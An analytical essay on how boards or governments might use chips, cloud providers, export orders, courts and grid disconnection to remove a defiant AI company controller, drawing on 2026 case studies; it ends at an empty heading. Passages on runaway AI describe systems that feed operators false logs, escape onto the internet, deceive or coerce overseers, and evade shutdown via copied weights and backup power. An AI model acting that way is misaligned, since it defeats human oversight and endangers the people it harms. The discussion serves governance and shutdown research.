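# Control of data centres and chips as a last resort for removing those who control advanced AI

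## What would it mean to remove an AI controller by controlling its hardware?

Advanced AI systems run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use large amounts of electricity. The organisations that build these systems often own only part of the equipment. They rent computers from cloud companies, buy chips from a few suppliers, and are subject to the law of the country where the data centre is located. Outsiders therefore have some power over them, and researchers and legislators have proposed using it to enforce safety rules or halt a dangerous system. A narrower use might be to remove the people in charge of an AI system when someone with the right to dismiss them has done so and they refuse to leave.

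The controller of an advanced AI system is the person, company or body that decides how to train, use and change it. The formal remover is the body, most often a board, that has the right to dismiss the controller under law, a charter or an agreement. A defiant controller is one who stays in place after being dismissed.

Suppose the board of an AI company votes to dismiss its chief executive. The vote is valid under the company's charter, but the chief executive calls it illegitimate and keeps working. She has the administrator passwords, and most of the engineers side with her. The company's model continues to answer customers. The board has appointed a successor, but the successor cannot log in to the company's systems.

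The case is invented, but much of it has happened to firms outside AI development. On 4 June 2020, the board of Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted to remove its head, Allen Wu. He stayed, and Che Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Arm complained he would not hand over the company chop, the seal that makes a Chinese company's documents binding. Almost two years later, Wu still ran the company with the support of some of the staff, and Ye (2022) described how this complicated the audit that Arm needed before it could list its shares. In April 2022 the board voted again, and the Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative for the company. Arm (2022) pointed to this registration when it declared the matter resolved, but six days later Wu was still refusing to leave.

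Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, went through a much faster version. Its board put the chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, on leave on 9 September 2026. Within 33 hours he was back in control and the three directors who had moved against him were gone. Roytburg (2026), in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*, found investors who could not explain how he had regained control.

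A dismissal works because other people act on it. Someone in IT closes an account, the bank changes a signature, and staff start taking instructions from the new person. If too few people cooperate, whoever has the formal power to remove the controller must find something the controller needs but does not hold. For an AI developer, the obvious candidate is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is a good point of control because outsiders can measure it and a small number of firms dominate several key steps in making the chips. The paper discusses compute as a way to enforce rules. Using it to remove a particular person extends that idea and would be demanding.

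Part of the difficulty is that running an AI model, called inference, takes far less compute than training it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report on cutting electricity to AI systems, that many more places could therefore run a given system than could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and harder to spot. A compute cutoff, meaning an end to the controller's use of some or all of its compute, could thus prevent a defiant controller from training its next model while the current one keeps running somewhere else.

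### Four things a cutoff might achieve

People who talk about "pulling the plug" on a developer can have quite different results in mind:

- Stopping the system. The model no longer trains, or no longer runs.
- Pressure. The controller stays, but changes conduct in order to get the compute back.
- Ouster. The controller gives up or loses its hold on the system.
- Succession. Someone else takes over a working system, which means the weights, the passwords, enough of the staff, and compute to run it on.

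Removal, strictly speaking, means both ouster and succession. It ends one controller's hold over the system and passes that hold to somebody else. Every lever discussed below, from court orders to switches inside chips, has to be judged by all four tests, and it can easily pass one and fail the others. For instance, a system can be stopped when nobody is trying to remove its controller. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises one such case, in which the AI company Anthropic shut off two models worldwide after a US government order in June 2026.

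People who can shut a system down may still be unable to regain control of it, as San Francisco found in 2008. Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, had made himself the only person with administrative access to the fibre-optic network that connected its departments. The city owned the routers and its staff had physical access to them. But Childs had stored the core configurations, the instructions the network needed to work, only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The usual way to recover a lost password involved a restart, which would also have erased them. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013), a power cut or an attempted password recovery would have left the core devices offline until Childs himself reloaded the configurations.

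The lockout lasted 12 days. Courthouse News reported that the network ran throughout without an outage, but nobody else could administer it. The city could have shut the network down at any moment, but that was little use because it wanted a working network. An AI controller could probably create a similar lockout by encrypting the weights and keeping the key.

The long fight over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, is a useful example of pressure. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, in October 2025. That month the Chinese side took direct control of the factories in China and declared that it would no longer follow the parent company's instructions, according to Caixin Global's (2026) chronology. Headquarters stopped shipping the Chinese unit wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are made. Euronews (2025) reported that headquarters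 gave the unit's refusal to pay as the reason and complained in the same statement that the unit was disregarding its instructions.

On 3 March 2026 headquarters went further and disabled the office accounts of all staff in China, which disrupted some production. Three days later the Chinese unit told clients that most of its operations were running again, according to Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* (2026). This is the unit's own account, and it had good reason to reassure customers. Still, five months of pressure had not brought the factories back under headquarters' control. Nexperia (2025) had conceded in November that its supply chain could not fully recover without the cooperation of its Chinese entities. The Chinese unit had the plants and the workforce, and it could work around much of what headquarters withheld. An AI developer that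 has lost its data centre is in a weaker position than the Chinese unit was, unless it can find another data centre.

Handing an AI system to a successor requires a different kind of power from disabling it. A July 2026 article in Lawfare, on Europe's dependence on American technology, distinguishes two things a government can do through a technology company. With a "kill switch", it disables a system by withholding the access or updates the system needs. With a "long arm", it makes the company hand over data or give assistance. A board that wants its model back needs something like the long arm, because somebody must be able to reach the stored weights, in usable form, and give them to the successor. Most proposed controls on AI hardware work like kill switches.

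### Who can reach the hardware

Physical leverage is the ability to deny a controller the chips, data centres or electricity its AI runs on. A leverage holder is a state or company with that ability. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at the universities of Oxford and Aalto, divides the question of who has "compute sovereignty" into three: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the chip suppliers come from. These questions also identify the main kinds of leverage holder.

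Host states have legal and physical power over the place where a data centre stands or a developer is based. They have courts, police and some authority over the electricity supply. Unlike companies, they can act against people and bank accounts as well as machines. There are few host states. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them. Those 132 were spread over 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training.

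Cloud providers and landlords have more direct access to the machines. A cloud provider owns or runs the servers that its customer rents, so it can close the account or disconnect particular machines. A landlord lets space and power to a customer who brings its own servers. It can control the door, the power feed and perhaps the network cable, but usually nothing inside the computers.

Foreign governments can also try to control data centres through these companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the study uses as a rough proxy for computing capacity. These figures are approximate because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects.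 An operator's home government can claim jurisdiction over the company even when the building is abroad, so two states may give it conflicting orders. The paper adds that claiming jurisdiction does not guarantee control, which depends on the government's power to enforce its claim and on whether the company cooperates.

Chip suppliers have less direct control. They can refuse further deliveries and withhold support, but chips already installed keep working unless the maker has designed them to depend on something external. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, outlines a data-center chip that would stop working if it didn't receive a regular message from the authorities.

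All of these parties can be in different countries. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, has remotely trained AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If INF Tech's management turned defiant, several parties other than its board could act. The Chinese government could reach the managers but would have no police power over the building, which the Indonesian government could enter. The data centre's operator could shut off access, probably within minutes, and Nvidia could decline to sell more chips.

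*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "intervention levels" at which someone could shut off an AI system. These run from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let the system act online. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control over the switch and the ability to carry out a shutdown order. An intervention owner need not be the technology's developer or owner. Colgan and colleagues' ladder of responses to a runaway system likewise puts data centre operators, network companies and utilities on its upper rungs.

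In a dispute over removal, a defiant controller can decline to act at any level where the developer is the only intervention owner. That leaves the levels where somebody else can intervene, and interventions there tend to be physical and blunt. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an infrastructure intervention can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that broader cuts risk more collateral damage. A cloud provider that can isolate one customer's machines is therefore a more useful ally for a board than a utility that would have to cut power to a building full of other tenants.

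### A defiant controller and a runaway system

Most writing on AI kill switches is about stopping AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, rather than removing the people who control them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and had roamed the internet unchecked for four days (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their own products. This makes sense when the developer wants the system to stop. When the developer is the problem, the switch helps only if someone else can order its use and enforce the order. Some of the proposals would let officials give such orders, but Klaassen and Frazier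 (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

Colgan and colleagues distinguish in passing between loss of control and two other problems, human misuse and ordinary system failure, because the latter two "have owners who can be ordered to act". A defiant controller belongs with those two. It has a legal address, assets to lose and employees who may not want to go to prison. Childs was sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to pay more than $1.4 million. A controller can also bargain, which makes pressure a realistic aim.

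In other ways a defiant controller is a harder opponent than a runaway AI system. It can hire lawyers, sign a contract with another data centre, and point to the customers who would lose service. It can also argue that its dismissal was unlawful, and sometimes it will be right. Hardly anyone would defend a runaway system's claim to keep running, but a cloud provider that receives conflicting instructions from a board and a chief executive has to decide whom to believe before it acts.

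The physical findings about a runaway AI apply almost unchanged to a defiant controller. Servers stop without power, whoever was giving them instructions, unless backup generators keep them running. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing it globally is almost impossible. A global cutoff would be just as hard against a controller who had placed copies of the weights in enough places.

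The findings about detection and speed apply less well to this case. A runaway agent may hide and feed its operators false logs, while a company's data centre is easier to find because it has a lease and an electricity bill. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut an escaped system's power fast enough. But a dispute over who runs a company can last for weeks, or for years as at Arm China, so a slow procedure may still be good enough. However, each week of delay also gives the controller time to move the weights.

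Vermeer doubts that anyone would want to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because shutting down a system disrupts operations and puts its operator at a competitive disadvantage. He was talking about systems that have gone wrong, but this concern may matter more when the aim is to remove a controller. A cloud provider that cuts off a defiant controller loses a large customer and takes on legal risk over a dispute inside another company.

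## Can a government stop an AI developer by legal order?

A supplier has less reason to hesitate when a government orders it to act, because it can cite the order in its defence if a customer sues. A government can also order the developer directly, under threat of prosecution. The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, and two of the company's models went offline worldwide within hours.

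### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, including help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no reasons and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance (News Times, 2026).

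Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to the government recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but said it would comply.

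The government apparently asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before issuing the export order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites press reports that the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, then gave it a ninety-minute ultimatum.

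The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic said the technique uncovered a few software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

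The Commerce Department has explained the order only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

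### Amazon's part

The trusted partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute suppliers. The record supports a weaker claim than that Amazon used the government to discipline its own customer. If Amazon had done so, that would be important evidence about who holds power over AI developers.

Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, and said that the order came after the government learned of their report. It is less certain who at Amazon told whom. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to the House committee, but he insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon did not respond when S&P Global asked for comment.

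None of these accounts describes Amazon asking for an export order or threatening to withhold compute. Amazon also didn't need to be a supplier to find the jailbreak, which was a way of prompting the model that any customer could have tried. Its reputation and access to senior officials probably mattered more than the compute it supplied.

### How the order ended

Talks lasted about two weeks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept a low profile, which helped to reduce friction. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce withdrew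 the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

Anthropic made one technical change that it has described in detail. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says this blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also published four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
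- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff, and a "significant compute allocation", for joint research and testing
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

It is hard to tell which of these resulted from government pressure. Anthropic wrote that the list mixed existing work with new proposals, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

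### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain goods, software or technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. BIS normally introduces new controls through a public rulemaking, with time for comments. It can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately.

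Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had not been under export controls until that day.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers that the letter cited. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for this order, because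 the order also shut out Canadians.

Commerce needed a further rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". If model weights are controlled technology, giving a French engineer at Anthropic's office access to the files containing them is fairly plainly a deemed export.

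A customer, by contrast, sends a question to a data centre and gets an answer back without ever seeing the model's weights, source code or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the technology, because BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export control to remote access. The bill would have little purpose if BIS already had that power.

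Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so Rozenshtein thinks an answer that helps somebody carry out a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item they would help to build.

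The other reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. If answers can leak the technology, access may amount to release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that programmers can, with effort, work back from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs.

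The critics seem to have the better case on ordinary customers, but the government's case is stronger on the weights. Rozenshtein, who thought the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic was legally dubious, called the framework for this order "facially plausible".

Export law also governs only what foreigners receive, a limit that matters more for removing a controller. Christakis reviewed the alternatives and found no clear power that the government could have used immediately to stop Americans from using an American company's model at home. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry towards defence needs, is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop.

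So the worldwide shutdown depended on Anthropic being unable to sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked passports could have complied fully with the letter and kept serving Americans. A defiant controller with American engineers and enough American customers could do the same, and could also keep training its next model.

No court appears to have settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued in Washington to overturn the order. The company claims that the government exceeded its powers under the export control and emergency powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the company with little to gain from the suit. Anthropic itself did not sue, so the government still has a tool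 whose legality is in doubt. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary testing process that the president set up in June.

### Pressure through the companies a developer depends on

A government that lacks the power to close down a developer may still be able to frighten the firms that do business with it. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried this with Anthropic a few months earlier in a dispute over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's model Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses".

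At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, other agencies and anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats this account of the meeting as undisputed.

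Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with the company, including non-military business. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon and compute to Anthropic, so the announcement, taken literally, would have forced it to choose between them. If Amazon had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost the compute it buys from Amazon.

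The formal orders were much narrower. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, the first time the government had done this to an American company. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeal court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only where they used Claude directly in work for the department. The government's lawyers later told the court that the wider boycott was no longer part of the case, according to hearing notes published by Lawfare.

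The two statutes send challenges to different courts, and the courts have disagreed:

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily bars the government from enforcing its ban on Claude |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second statute |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all claims |
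| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the second statute, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. She also held that the statute gave Hegseth no authority for the boycott by contractors. The government's own conduct counted against it, because days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards.

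The appeals court in Washington applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it. Anthropic argued that the Act covers only hostile actors. The majority replied that the statute concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that any supplier who openly enforces its contract terms could now count as a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made much the same point in her dissent.

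On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling against the boycott also stands, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

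This makes the supplier route look weak in law, but it might be stronger in practice, because a cloud provider with billions of dollars in government contracts might drop a customer long before a judge rules. A month passed between Hegseth's announcement and the first injunction. Amazon and the other large providers kept working with Anthropic, which suggests they either doubted the threat or thought Anthropic's business was worth the risk.

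### Four outcomes, two cases

The June order blocked two models for 18 days, but only for users. Anthropic could still train new models and sell its older ones. The order worked fairly well as pressure, since Anthropic added a safeguard and promised closer cooperation. It did not remove the people running the company, who were the same in July as in May. No successor took control of the models either, since the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers and no official tried to give them to anyone else.

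The Pentagon's campaign achieved less. It pushed Claude out of military systems, but Anthropic kept its two restrictions and went to court, even though it told the judges it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Anthropic reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable 5, then withdrew it within hours when a letter threatened criminal penalties. This does not show that developers generally obey legal orders, because Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. More importantly, Anthropic's leaders could obey and keep their jobs, whereas a controller whose board has dismissed her loses her position by complying.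 The same threat therefore gives her much less reason to give in.

The government also acted on its own behalf in both cases, and no board had asked it for help removing a chief executive who would not leave. An export letter must be based on risks from foreign access, and a supply chain designation on risks to government systems. A board that had validly voted to dismiss its chief executive would have trouble making its complaint fit either ground.

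### If the developer refuses

Because Anthropic complied, nobody has seen what the government would do if a developer refused. The obvious first step is prosecution. A person who wilfully breaks the export control statute can go to prison for up to 20 years. But a trial could take a year or more, and the defendants would argue that remote access is not an export, which is a respectable defence on the analysis above. Prosecutors can also seek forfeiture of property. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) asked a court to forfeit equipment that it linked to illegal exports to the Chinese military. In theory a similar claim could reach servers that a developer used to break an export order, though forfeiture is slow too.

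An injunction would probably be more effective. The government would ask a federal judge to order the developer to stop. The judge would have to consider whether the export letter was lawful, which is a real obstacle. But if the judge granted the injunction, the developer could no longer rely on its doubts about export law. It would have to obey while it appealed, and the court could punish disobedience as criminal contempt even if a higher court later overturned the order. The judge could also fine the company for each day it disobeyed, or jail its officers until they complied.

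Federal court rules also extend an injunction to the company's employees, and to outsiders who know of the order and actively help the company break it. An engineer or cloud provider who kept the model running after seeing the order would therefore risk punishment too. A controller who is willing to go to jail to keep her position would still need many others willing to do the same.

Commerce's BIS can also send an "is informed" letter directly to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all sold access to Fable 5 through their own platforms. Such a letter would have the same limit as the first. BIS could use it to make Amazon stop serving foreigners, but probably not to make Amazon stop renting servers in Virginia to an American company for the use of other Americans. To stop those rentals, the government would need the injunction or a new law such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

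Arresting the controller would remove her from the office, but it would not give her successor the passwords, and her deputies might carry on without her, as happened at Nexperia's Chinese unit. Her successor would need a different order that settled who was in charge and made the losing side hand over the system. The board would normally have to bring that case. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a fast-track court procedure for deciding who validly holds a corporate office.

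A board with such a judgment, backed by contempt powers, would be in a far stronger position than Commerce was in June. It would still need someone at the company or the data centre to carry the judgment out. If the staff stayed loyal to the old controller and the cloud provider waited for advice from its own lawyers, the authorities would have to go to the data centre themselves.

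## Can a government cut the power or seize the data centre?

Officials can have a data centre's electricity cut off, or they can go in and take it over. Cutting the power doesn't require anyone to enter the building or understand the computers, but Colgan and colleagues, who studied how officials might stop a runaway AI, found that US law makes it hard to do quickly.

### Six rungs

Colgan and colleagues put six possible responses in order, ending with the least precise and most costly. The table lists them, with a last column for cases where the controller is defiant.

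| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail against a runaway system | With a defiant controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it does, or nobody is watching closely | Everyone already knows about the dispute |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about | The controller refuses, but the cloud provider might agree |
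| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | The controller refuses |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | The controller may be the operator |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data centre landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit | Even a partial cut hurts a business with customers |
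| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves abroad | The same, and the controller can sue |

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid matters only when the earlier steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues identify four ways they could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, its own systems may have been turned against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. A capable AI could try to bring about all four at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. If the AI's controller defies a dismissal, the developer is unwilling from the start, and disagreement is also likely because everyone who might act would be arguing about whether the dismissal was valid.

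The paper's example is less extreme than a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency of that size. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in somebody else's data centre. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. False logs keep the firm from noticing. The original developer cannot step in, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version.

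A boardroom dispute is much less alarming than an AI extorting hospitals. If officials would hesitate to break the law to stop the AI, they would be very unlikely to break it to help a board remove its chief executive.

### Why officials can't just call the utility

American electricity law exists mostly to keep the power on. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and that the people who wrote them did not imagine a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. The Federal Power Act, for instance, lets the Energy Secretary give emergency orders about generating and delivering electricity, but Congress had shortages in mind. Using that authority to cut off one customer because of what it does with its computers would be legally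 doubtful.

Utilities disconnect customers under rules that state regulators approve, usually for unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. A utility that cut off a paying customer at an official's request might be breaking those rules and could owe the customer a lot of money.

The law is a bigger obstacle to cutting a data centre's power than the equipment. Under a 2025 Texas statute, new data centres and other very large users must accept disconnection when the grid is close to failing. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* advises local governments to write a similar power into their approval of a data centre's energy supply, so that a city could reduce or temporarily shut off the supply in an emergency such as a heatwave. These powers exist to protect other electricity users, but a legislature could extend them to cover a court's finding that a controller has no right to be in charge. The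 switches would already be in place. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

They list five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including that the machines may be hard to find, the site may have backup power, and it may be unclear which institution can legally order what. They think the realistic route is through the courts if private firms will not act voluntarily, with disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

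Courts may be too slow to stop a runaway AI, which could copy itself to another site before a judge rules. They look more useful against a defiant controller, because there is somebody to sue, fine or arrest, and a judge can grant a temporary order within days, sometimes hours, before hearing the full case.

A court judgment might even avoid the problem with electricity law, which concerns cutting off a customer who wants to stay connected. If the AI company holds the account with the utility, and a court rules that the board's appointee speaks for the company, the appointee can ask the utility to disconnect the site. The utility would then only be following its customer's instructions. If the company rents the building, the landlord probably holds the account, so the appointee would have to ask the landlord instead.

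The controller's lawyers would appeal, ask the court to suspend the judgment in the meantime, and warn the utility that it will be liable if it cuts the power and the judgment is later overturned. A cautious utility might well wait for the outcome of the appeal.

### What happens when the grid connection goes

On the morning of 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centres in the area disconnected themselves from the grid and moved about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup generation, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other mid-Atlantic states. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's operating committee, called it the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, put the fall in demand at about 3.8%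 of the total on PJM's grid.

Two smaller events of the same kind had already happened in Virginia. About 70 data centres disconnected from the grid in July 2024 and about 40 in February 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by the blog MishTalk. The second group had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. C3 NewsMag's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid* gives 60 for the first event and explains that the disconnection was a response to a standard safety mechanism that protects chips from voltage swings. Colgan and colleagues argue against relying on a power cut, citing two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid.

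*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how the data centres' batteries take over at once and power the computers until the generators are running. Nobody was trying to shut these data centres down, but a deliberate disconnection would look much the same from inside the building.

Backup power can keep a data centre running for days after it loses grid power. Gottlieb, citing Virginia's environment department, reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that data centres in Loudoun County used backup power for several days after a fire knocked out the substation serving them in the summer of 2025. Most backup generators burn diesel and need more delivered once their tanks are empty. Authorities who cut the power would therefore also have to stop fuel deliveries, which shouldn't be hard at a known site if they have a court order. Waiting for the tanks to run dry would be far too slow against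 a runaway AI, but it might be fast enough in a boardroom dispute.

A power cut may stop training sooner than it stops the model that customers are using. Developers have less reason to pay for backup power on machines that only do training, because a training run can resume from a saved copy, while paying customers expect the service to stay up.

Cutting off a very large site also carries some risk for everyone else on the grid, because supply has to match demand at every moment. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains that when a lot of demand disappears at once, the operator may struggle to take enough supply offline to prevent damage to power plants. But PJM and the local utility coped with an unplanned loss of 3,800 megawatts of demand, so they could probably cope with losing one campus if they knew in advance and reduced its supply in stages.

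### Campuses with their own power plants

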